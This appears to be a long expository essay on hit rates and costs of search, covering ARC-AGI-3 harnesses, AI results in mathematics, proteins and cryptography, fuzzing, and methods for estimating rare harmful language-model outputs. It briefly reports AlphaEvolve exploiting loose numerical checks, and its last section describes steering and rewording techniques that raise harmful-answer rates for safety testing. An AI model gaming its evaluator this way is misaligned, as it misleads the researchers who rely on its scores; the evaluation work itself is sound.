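The model's weights stayed the same, so the entire gain came from its memory of earlier trials. Memory helps far more here than on the silent lock, because a discovery such as "this key rotates the block" applies to every later move, and a player who forgets it has to rediscover it.

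Tripling the score doesn't mean dividing the number of actions by three. Because of the square, a system that completed the same levels with 41% fewer actions would show the same gain, and some of it must come from completing more levels. OpenAI ran the test itself, on games that are easier than those in the official evaluation, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra on the semi-private games point the same way:

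| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort. On games that Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the adapter.

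Headlines that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% therefore mixed gains from the model with gains from the harness. The technology site TNW pointed this out when it corrected its own coverage in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

#### Does the score measure the model or the system?

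ARC Prize originally kept special harnesses off its official leaderboard because a harness can contain its designer's solutions. Researchers at Duke University built one when they had access to three of the public games. In a variant of another game, tr87, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness's designers had evidently supplied a strategy that happened to suit one game but not the other.

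The provider adapter is different because it contains no information about the games. It preserves what the model itself has found out, as a person's memory does. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but still holds that a future general intelligence should manage with the standard harness. Using the standard harness is a reasonable test of adaptability. But the score with memory seems more informative about how efficiently people can expect an AI system to search, since OpenAI trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way.

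The model matters as well as the memory. With retained reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the easier games, while Astra reached 99.9% on the harder ones with a similar set-up. RHAE measures the model and harness together, so a comparison of two models is fair only if each has a harness that lets it use what it learns.

A fairly small model can do well with good records. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics card. The agent tries a few actions at a time and writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, which it can consult after its working memory fills up. Its weights don't change during a game. The entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, and Frieder credits many design choices together for this, not just the files.

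### What counting actions leaves out

RHAE counts only moves in the game as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the metric does not penalise computation time. Once a system has worked out the rules, it can build a copy of the game, try thousands of plans there and play only the best one.

Astra did this when ARC Prize gave it a harness that let it run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and the guards' patrols, and used another to check its predictions against the real game. This takes understanding, because a copy of the game with the wrong rules would produce bad plans. But once a system knows the rules, it earns the same score whether it finds a plan by insight or by brute force inside the copy.

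Cost gives some idea of the hidden work. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. People would score far better than Astra if the score were based on cost, even though Astra made about half as many moves.

RHAE also does not account for what a player learned before the game began, although Chollet's definition does. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) illustrates how much prior training can matter. On ARC-AGI-1, the best system built on a language model scored 87.5%, while the best network trained only on ARC puzzles scored 40.3%, though the two also differed in size and computation. People bring years of experience to the games too, and nobody knows how to measure that experience and a model's training on the same scale.

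Developers can also prepare a system for a particular benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number-to-colour code for ARC puzzles in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code, so its training data very probably included ARC data. *ARC-AGI-3* limits this advantage by making the hidden games unlike the public ones. It acknowledges that developers could still train a system on large numbers of artificial look-alikes, and the score would not distinguish that system from one that had seen nothing similar.

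An efficient sequence of moves is weak evidence of how a system found it. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts that RHAE captures differences that accuracy misses, but argues that RHAE can't show whether a person and a model formed the same concepts. Testing that would require researchers to change the rules or the evidence and see whether the system's reasoning changes to match.

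### AlexNot and the cost of a solved puzzle

Scoring two systems by the computation they use instead of the actions they take can reverse their ranking. AlexNot (2026), a program by Nicky Case and Nora Danger, contains no neural network. It looks for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's example grids, on the principle that the shortest accurate description is probably the right rule. It uses an evolutionary search, with hand-written detectors for patterns such as movement and counting to help choose which programs to try.

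Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025 whose designers had removed every puzzle that brute force could solve. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, solved 24% of a private set at $0.20 per puzzle. Dividing the cost per puzzle by the fraction solved gives about $0.0003 per solved puzzle for AlexNot and $0.83 for NVARC.

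This comparison is rough because the two sets of puzzles were different, and AlexNot's percentage amounts to only 16 puzzles out of 120. The low cost also excludes the effort of writing the detectors. More importantly, it applies only to the puzzles AlexNot can solve. GPT-6.2 solved 95.8% of ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles, and a cheap program that never finds the rule can't replace it on most of those. The two approaches can still work together. AlexNot and NVARC combined scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and AlexNot's part takes under five minutes for 240 puzzles.

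### Predicting what one more search will gain

An efficient searcher also has to know when to stop, which depends on how much another search would improve the chance of success. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) tested how well anyone can predict that gain for AI agents that search the web. They saved an agent's state partway through a question, then repeatedly had it answer from that point, either with no more searches or with up to three more.

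On a set of 400 questions, allowing search raised the success rate from 69.4% to 73.6%, but also raised the average token count from 1,069 to 6,829. Across a larger set of 1,632 questions, the gain averaged 5.7 percentage points with a standard deviation of 21.4, so search helped a lot on some questions but made no difference or even hurt on others.

The methods that Ning and colleagues tested explained less than 2% of this variation, and increasing the training data from 20 questions to 1,100 hardly helped. Past results did help them predict how likely the agent was to answer correctly, but that likelihood doesn't show whether a search would help. An agent may be right 95% of the time on one question and 10% on another whether or not it searches, so the search is wasted on both.

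Better predictions would be valuable. If tokens cost $1 per million and an extra correct answer is worth 20 cents, a chooser that could watch two free trial runs of each option did better than any fixed policy, by the equivalent of 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. In practice, trial runs use tokens. One realistic rule has the agent answer twice without searching and search only if the answers disagree. Compared with always searching, this rule saved 3,451 tokens per question but used 2,210 of them on the two trial answers. It also lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, a loss worth more than the tokens it saved.

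These results come mainly from one model, DeepSeek's Flash, and fairly simple statistical predictors, so a better predictor may exist.

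## Rare finds by AI systems in mathematics, biology and security

A benchmark fixes the problems in advance and records every failure. But when an AI system settles an open question in mathematics, designs a protein or finds a weakness in a cipher, the public usually hears much more about the success than about the attempts. Comparing such a system with blind search or earlier methods requires both hit rates and the resources each method uses per trial. Some of these numbers exist in these fields, but rarely all of them for the same target.

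### OpenAI's run on 4,000 open problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The manuscripts cover 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

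The hit rate is therefore 9.3% if any progress counts and about 5.9% if only full solutions do. Blind search is not a useful comparison because its hit rate would be effectively zero. There are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 50, and even a trillion trillion valid proofs of the same theorem would be a negligible fraction of them.

The record of human mathematicians is a better baseline. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of papers mention them, and counted how many had fallen:

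| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

For fifty years, people resolved about 1% of these problems a year. AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, then resolved nearly a third of the 300 within about six months.

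These yearly rates can't be converted into hit rates per trial, because nobody knows how many mathematicians worked on each problem or how often they tried. The models also started from everything those mathematicians had published, including their partial results. The six months cover the first pass over a stock of old problems. As with repeated sampling, the first attempts solve the problems with high hit rates, so a second pass by the same model over the remaining 3,600 or so would probably solve a smaller share.

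OpenAI's model does not seem to have been less likely to make progress on famous problems. Leech and colleagues report that the October results include 90 of the top 500 problems in one AI-made ranking. The model tried at most all 500, so it made progress on at least 18% of the ones it tried, compared with at most about 8% of the rest. Perhaps famous problems have more earlier work to build on, or OpenAI put more effort into them. In Binder's own ranking, the rate of progress has little relation to rank outside the top ten.

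Each "trial" in this run also involved a lot of computation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens. In that much text, a model can repeatedly try an approach, find the gap in it and start on another. The 9.3% is therefore the hit rate of whole investigations, each with a search inside it, and isn't comparable to the hit rate of a single sampled answer.

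### What a solution costs

Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of this computation costs between $100 and $1,000. Binder separately estimates that finding a solution costs $110 on average, based on nine problems with usable data. Translating a solution into Lean for checking cost an average of $940 over 49 problems. If the two sets of problems are comparable, checking a solution costs eight or nine times as much as finding it. For human mathematicians, Binder assumes one paper's worth of work, about 0.37 years of full-time research, and calls this a rough lower bound. Some results take much longer, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, on which Andrew Wiles spent seven years.

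The averages hide some very expensive cases. Binder puts the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, at $2.7 million. One of the October papers proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, never have a real part above 7/8. OpenAI noted that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean far more than three hours of computation. (The Riemann hypothesis, proved in November, puts the real part of every such zero in the critical strip at exactly 1/2.)

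More importantly, these costs cover only the runs that succeeded, and the cost per success has to include the failures. If a failed run used as much computation as a successful one, each of the 372 results took about 11 runs, or 32 hours of computation, and each full solution took about 17 runs, or 51 hours. At Leech and colleagues' prices, a full solution would then cost between $1,700 and $17,000. The cost could be lower if the model stopped early on hopeless problems, or higher if failed runs continued until they hit a limit. Even $17,000 is much less than a third of a mathematician's yearly salary in most rich countries.

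### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

A counterexample is a single object that disproves a general claim. A program can often search for one by generating objects and testing each, whereas a proof of the claim has to cover every case, usually infinitely many. Some mathematicians therefore suspected in mid-2026 that language models were mostly good at finding counterexamples.

In Binder's data, counterexamples are no more common among AI results than among human ones. For the top 300 problems, explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds make up a third of both groups. In the October release, 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which is also about a fifth.

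The share of successes that were counterexamples doesn't show how often the model succeeded when there was a counterexample to find. If 400 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems had a counterexample and the other 3,600 did not, the model would have succeeded on 19.5% of the first group and 8.2% of the second, so its success rate would have been more than twice as high on problems with counterexamples. The real rates can't be calculated, because nobody knows which of the unsolved problems are false. Comparing models with people partly avoids this difficulty, since both drew on much the same stock of famous problems. The comparison suggests that models have no special advantage over mathematicians in finding counterexamples, which is a weaker claim than that models are equally good at finding proofs and counterexamples.

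### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches in a very different way. It keeps a store of programs and improves them in a loop:

1. It picks a good program from the store and shows it to a language model, along with other programs and their scores.
2. The language model proposes changes.
3. An evaluator runs the changed program and scores the result.
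4. Promising programs go into the store, where they can become the starting point for later changes.

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search in which a language model supplies the mutations. Random edits to a program nearly always break it, while a model trained on code proposes edits that at least run and often make sense. The search also needs a score that separates near misses from hopeless attempts, so AlphaEvolve suits problems where the goal is to find the best possible object, such as the densest packing of some shapes. One early success was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

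Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 open problems and beat it on about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a later application to 67 problems, including failures. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

The programs the researchers evolved were often search methods themselves. Each had a fixed amount of time to look for a good object and was scored on the best one it found. One call to the language model, which takes a lot of computation, could then start a very large number of trials that each took little computation on an ordinary processor. In another mode, the program had to give a construction for every size of the problem, and the researchers could sometimes find a general pattern in the code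 and prove it.

AlphaEvolve's 20% is hard to compare with OpenAI's 9.3%, because a gain in the fourth decimal place can count as an improvement for AlphaEvolve, while most of the October results are proofs. AlphaEvolve's evaluator is also easier to fool than Lean. Georgiev and colleagues found that the system exploited loose numerical checks, for instance by producing objects that met the conditions only up to rounding error, so they had to tighten the evaluators. They also got better results when the prompt included advice from someone who knew the problem well.

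### Proteins that bind

Protein research is one of the few fields where somebody has measured the hit rate of blind search. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so a chain of 80 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible sequences. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about six trillion random chains of this length and looked for those that bind ATP, a small molecule that carries energy in cells.

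Keefe and Szostak attached each of six trillion random proteins to the RNA that encodes it, washed the mixture over fixed ATP, kept what stuck, copied its RNA and made new proteins from the copies. After many rounds, four unrelated families of ATP-binding proteins remained. They estimated that about one random sequence in 10¹¹ binds ATP as well as these do. Four families in six trillion is closer to one in 10¹², and the higher estimate presumably allows for binders lost during the procedure.

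*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes lab tests of proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). Taken at face value, that hit rate is about ten billion times that of random sequences, a gain of 33 bits, the same as from knowing the full combination of the ten-dial lock.

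The first figure is for binding ATP, a small molecule, while OpenAI's designs were for five other targets. This difference may matter less than expected. In a related experiment, also from 2001, David Wilson, Keefe and Szostak started with about 10¹³ random sequences and found 20 that bind the protein streptavidin, or one in 500 billion before allowing for losses. But ATP and streptavidin are only two targets, and streptavidin is known for binding other molecules unusually well.

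The thresholds differ too. Keefe and Szostak's proteins had to stay bound through repeated rounds of washing. A designed protein usually passes a lab test if it shows binding at a chosen concentration, and a higher concentration reveals weaker binders. If the threshold for random sequences were equally loose, more than one in 10¹¹ would pass.

The hit rate also depends on whether it counts every generated design or only those tested in the lab. In OpenAI's tests, specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. Suppose the software had generated 100 designs for every one tested, and all the untested ones would have failed. The hit rate would then be 11% per tested protein but only 0.11% per generated design. The 0.11% figure would be a better measure of how well the model designs proteins, although 11% would be the right figure for planning laboratory work.

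The ten-billionfold gain shrinks most when measured by cost per binder. Six trillion random proteins fit in a test tube and cost almost nothing each, while each designed protein has to be made and tested individually. Suppose, for illustration, that the tube experiment costs $50,000 and testing one design costs $100. At a rate of one in 10¹¹, the tube holds about 60 binders. If the experiment recovered them all, each would cost about $830, compared with $910 for a designed binder. If it recovered only four, each would cost $12,500, about 14 times as much as a designed one.

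The fairer comparison is with earlier design software, and the general-purpose model doesn't stand out against it. In 2022 Longxing Cao and colleagues at the University of Washington had to test between 15,000 and 100,000 designs per target because so few worked. A year later Joseph Watson and colleagues introduced RFdiffusion, a neural network trained on protein structures. They tested about 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19% of the designs bound overall, which they estimated was roughly a hundredfold improvement over the earlier method. So the large gain in hit rate came from a specialised system in 2023. OpenAI's result shows that a general-purpose model can now do much of the same work by reasoning and writing code.

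### Halving the strength of a key

In cryptography, a cipher's specification sets the key length, which determines how many keys a blind search might have to try. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

An attack that "halves the strength" of such a key sounds as if it halved this time. Halving the time removes only one bit. Halving the strength removes 64 of the 128, which replaces the number of trials by its square root:

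| Strength | Trials | Time at a trillion trials a second |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10¹⁹ years |
| 127 bits | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁸ years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 213 days |

Grover's quantum algorithm has the same effect on a black-box search. Designers can restore the original margin by doubling the target strength, but larger keys and signatures take more storage and computation.

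In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK is a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users were exposed.

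Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme like HAWK by estimating how much work the best known attack would take, not by counting keys. They express that work in bits, as the length of a key that would take as long to guess. The figure therefore depends on which attacks people have found so far. HAWK was no weaker in August than in June, but the earlier figure turned out to be too high.

The table above shows how much work it takes to search for a key, which gives that search a measurable baseline. The model searched for a better way of finding keys, and no one has ever stated a hit rate for that search, blind or otherwise. Comparing the model's 60 hours with the reviewers' two years overstates the model's advantage, because the reviewers had many other candidates to examine and did not work on HAWK continuously. People also make such finds quickly once they have the right idea. In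 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, about a signature scheme that had reached the final round of an earlier US competition. Comparing the model with Beullens would require knowing how many schemes each had studied without finding anything.

### Why random testing runs out of flaws

Software testers have long used *fuzzers*, programs that feed another program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and watch for crashes. This is close to blind search, though many fuzzers also keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter those further, which guides the search slightly.

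In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk studied how the number of flaws a fuzzer finds grows with computing power, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time. But to find more flaws in the same time, the tester has to multiply the number of machines for each additional batch of the same size.

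To see why, suppose one random input in a million triggers a program's first flaw, one in two million triggers the second, one in four million triggers the third, and so on. As with repeated sampling, N inputs mostly reveal flaws with hit rates above about 1/N, so each doubling of N reveals about one more flaw. Finding twenty more flaws takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many inputs.

The result holds for a given way of sampling. A flaw that random inputs trigger once in a trillion tries may be obvious to somebody who reads the code, so a new method can find many flaws at once. Google saw this on a small scale in 2024, when it had language models write the short test programs that point a fuzzer at particular parts of a project. These programs found 26 flaws, including one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Google thought that this flaw had probably been there for two decades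 and that human-written test programs could not have reached it.

### The flaws recorded in 2026

The number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026).

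Given Böhme and Falk's result, a doubling in one year is striking, because more of the same random testing would have needed vastly more machines. A doubling is what one would expect if language models sample flaws differently from fuzzers. But the count can't give a hit rate, because it leaves out how much code people and models examined, how many false alarms they discarded and how much computation they used. More people may also have been looking, since finding a flaw now takes less skill. The surge also doesn't show that AI systems avoid the exponential growth in computation needed to find more flaws. They may be finding the flaws that are easy for them, as fuzzers once did, and may slow down later.

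The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but the number they exploit has grown because more flaws are being recorded. At that share, the number is about 1,400 for 2026 so far and would have been under 700 for 2025. The 2026 share may still rise, because attackers have had less time to use the newest flaws.

AI systems are finding security flaws faster than people are fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of the public ledger in which Anthropic lists flaws its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a fix. Some of the rest had been reported too recently for anyone to have fixed them. Still, for each flaw, a maintainer has to confirm it, change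 the code without breaking anything and release a new version, which users then have to install. More efficient search doesn't speed up those steps unless AI systems take them over too.

### Unreported failures and human help

In August 2026, two months before the large release, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the token cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, read this as under $2,000 per problem, though the wording could also mean all ten together. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without success.

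A mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated an unconfirmed rumour that the company had tried about 500. If so, the hit rate was 2%, and if failures cost as much as successes, each solution cost fifty times the quoted amount, or $100,000 on Willison's reading and $10,000 on the other. The rumour may be wrong, but the announcement would have read the same either way. OpenAI's claim in October was far more informative because it gave the figure of 4,000, even though a hit rate of 9.3% sounds less impressive than ten solutions out of ten.

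We can't tell from the number of problems how much help the model got. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October results, as Leech and colleagues note. A prompt that suggests a promising approach counts the same as one that only states the problem, but a good suggestion can save a searcher many bits. In Anthropic's cryptography work, Willison noticed a prompt telling the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The prompt contains no cryptography, but it kept the model from settling for something easier. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, says he guided the approach until the model overtook him near the end (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). We don't know how long either would have needed alone.

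Some tests avoid these gaps by fixing the list of problems and the budget beforehand. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a run on all ten problems of a challenge set by outside mathematicians, so OpenAI could not leave out the failures. Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem in its collection of open problems, with the same tools and a limit of a million output tokens per run (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Anyone can calculate a hit rate and a cost per success from such a test, but it gives little evidence of what a model could do with a larger budget. A million-token limit would have stopped work on the Navier–Stokes solution long before it was finished and, if Leech and colleagues' estimate is right, would also have stopped many of the October runs.

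## Estimating how often a model will produce a rare harmful output

Before releasing a language model, a developer needs to know how often it will produce harmful outputs that never appeared in testing. This is a hit rate, as in any search, with harmful outputs as the target. The developer can estimate it by counting failures in a large random test, but if the rate is very low, the test has to be impractically large.

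### What a clean test rules out

If each query has a probability p of producing a harmful output, the chance that n independent tests produce none is about e⁻ⁿᵖ, as in any blind search. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the rate | Failures a day this still allows, at a billion queries a day |
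|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

If a model answers a billion queries a day and one in 100 million produces a harmful output, it would produce about ten harmful outputs a day, but a test of a million queries would have a 99% chance of finding none.

Measuring a rate takes even more tests than ruling it out. The relative error of a simple count is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100/p tests. For a rate of one in 100,000, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure as ten million model runs. With far fewer tests than 1/p, the count is almost always zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that a count of zero can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one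 of 10⁻²⁰.

High average scores can hide failures much more common than this. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts in families of four. One task was to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When all four tries at a family had to be right, their average fell to 85.8%. Independent failures would cause a similar drop, since 0.97⁴ is 89% and 0.96⁴ is 85%.

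These were wrong answers, not harmful ones. The rates also don't carry over to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a prompt that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly. Even a perfect score on 544 independent prompts would rule out only failure rates above about 0.55%, which is equivalent to 5.5 million failures in a billion queries.

### Rare answers and rare queries

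A model's overall failure rate is an average over queries, and very different patterns can produce the same average. If ten answers in a billion are harmful, every query might have a one-in-100-million chance of a harmful answer, or ten queries in the billion might always produce one while the rest never do. In the first case, a tester can find harmful answers by sampling any query enough times. In the second, a tester who never tries one of those ten queries won't find any, however many answers they sample.

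Most safety tests vary the queries and sample only one or a few answers to each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their bank details. None of the requests used a jailbreak. The five models were small and had all had safety training, and another model judged the answers. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer:

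| Model | One answer, always choosing the most probable token | 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors.

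### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws answers from an altered model that produces harmful outputs often, and then corrects for the alteration. Let P(y) be the probability that the real model gives answer y, Q(y) the probability that the altered model does, and h(y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The real model's failure rate is the sum of P(y)h(y) over all answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) gives

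Σ P(y) h(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the altered model, in which each harmful answer counts with a weight of P(y)/Q(y). For example, suppose there are two harmful answers:

| Answer | Real model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | 1 in a million | 10% | 0.00001 |
| B (harmful) | 3 in a million | 20% | 0.000015 |
| All others (harmless) | the rest | 70% | counted as 0 |

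A thousand samples from the altered model contain about 100 A's and 200 B's. Their weights add up to 0.001 + 0.003 = 0.004, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate, four in a million. The typical error is about 5%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million answers to be as accurate.

The altered model has to give every important kind of harmful answer often enough to appear in a typical run. Suppose the real model also gives a third harmful answer, C, ten times in a million, and the altered model gives it just as rarely. The true rate is now 14 in a million. About 99 runs in 100 contain no C, so their estimates are about four in a million and look precise. The remaining run contains one C, with a weight of 1, which raises its estimate to about 1,000 in a million. The average over many runs is correct, but the estimate from almost every run is far too low.

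Angell and colleagues made their altered models by *steering*. They averaged a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes in its layers, over a set of harmful examples and over a set of safe ones. They then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the activations while the model wrote its answer. To keep the altered model close to the real one, they mixed the two models' token probabilities and switched back to the real model after a chosen number of tokens. After that, both models give each token the same probability, so the rest of the answer doesn't affect the weight.

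The resulting estimates mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 plain samples but used a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. About 500 were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000. Estimates of much lower rates are hard to check because 10,000 plain samples would usually contain no failures. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

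Because their estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could measure how much the wording of a request affects the rate of harmful answers. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates took fewer samples to produce a harmful answer. The rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another wording of the same request.

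*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) makes rare answers common without steering, by taking a random walk through complete texts. At each step, a program cuts the current text off at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours the rare property. The paper tests this on a small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes something very hard to read. Successive texts share much of their wording, so each adds less information than an independent sample would.

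### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling has to produce examples of the rare output, which is sometimes infeasible even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Its outputs look random, so the probability of any particular one should be about 2⁻²⁵⁶, but nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen output.

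*Activation extrapolation* uses only ordinary samples, none of which needs to contain the rare output. In the simplest version, the rare output is a single token. On each sampled input, the tester records how far the token's score falls below the highest score of any token. The tester then fits a bell curve to these gaps and calculates the probability that the gap closes. If the average gap is 5, that probability is about three in ten million with a standard deviation of 1, and about 27 in ten million with a standard deviation of 1.1. A 10% error in the standard deviation therefore changes the estimate about ninefold.

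Wu and Hilton also developed a better version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which splits the activations just before the output into two parts and recombines them. Suppose the rare token appears only when both parts have unusual values. Among 1,000 sampled inputs, one has an unusual first part and a different one has an unusual second part, so the token never appears. Combining every first part with every second part gives a million artificial cases, one of which produces the token, so the estimated probability is one in a million.

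This is correct if the two parts vary independently. If unusual values tend to occur together, the true rate is higher, and if they never occur together, it is zero. The method ensures the parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, especially at their extremes.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting*, also called subset simulation, divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a failure requires a score above some level L₃, and L₁ and L₂ are lower levels, then

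P(above L₃) = P(above L₁) × P(above L₂, given above L₁) × P(above L₃, given above L₂)

Engineers have used this method for over two decades to estimate how often structures fail. A typical version has four steps:

1. Sample some inputs and score how close each one comes to causing a failure.
2. Set a level that a tenth of the samples exceed, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors and make random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes a copy back below the level.
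4. Repeat with higher levels until the samples reach the failure level, then multiply the shares.

For a rate of one in 100,000, this takes five levels. With 20,000 samples per level, the total is about 100,000 samples, a hundredth of what plain sampling needs.

Splitting helps with the ten-dial lock if each dial clicks at its correct digit. The levels are then "first dial correct", "first two dials correct" and so on. Each has a probability of one in ten given the one before, and the product is 10⁻¹⁰. On the silent lock, all wrong settings look the same, so there are no intermediate levels and splitting can't help.

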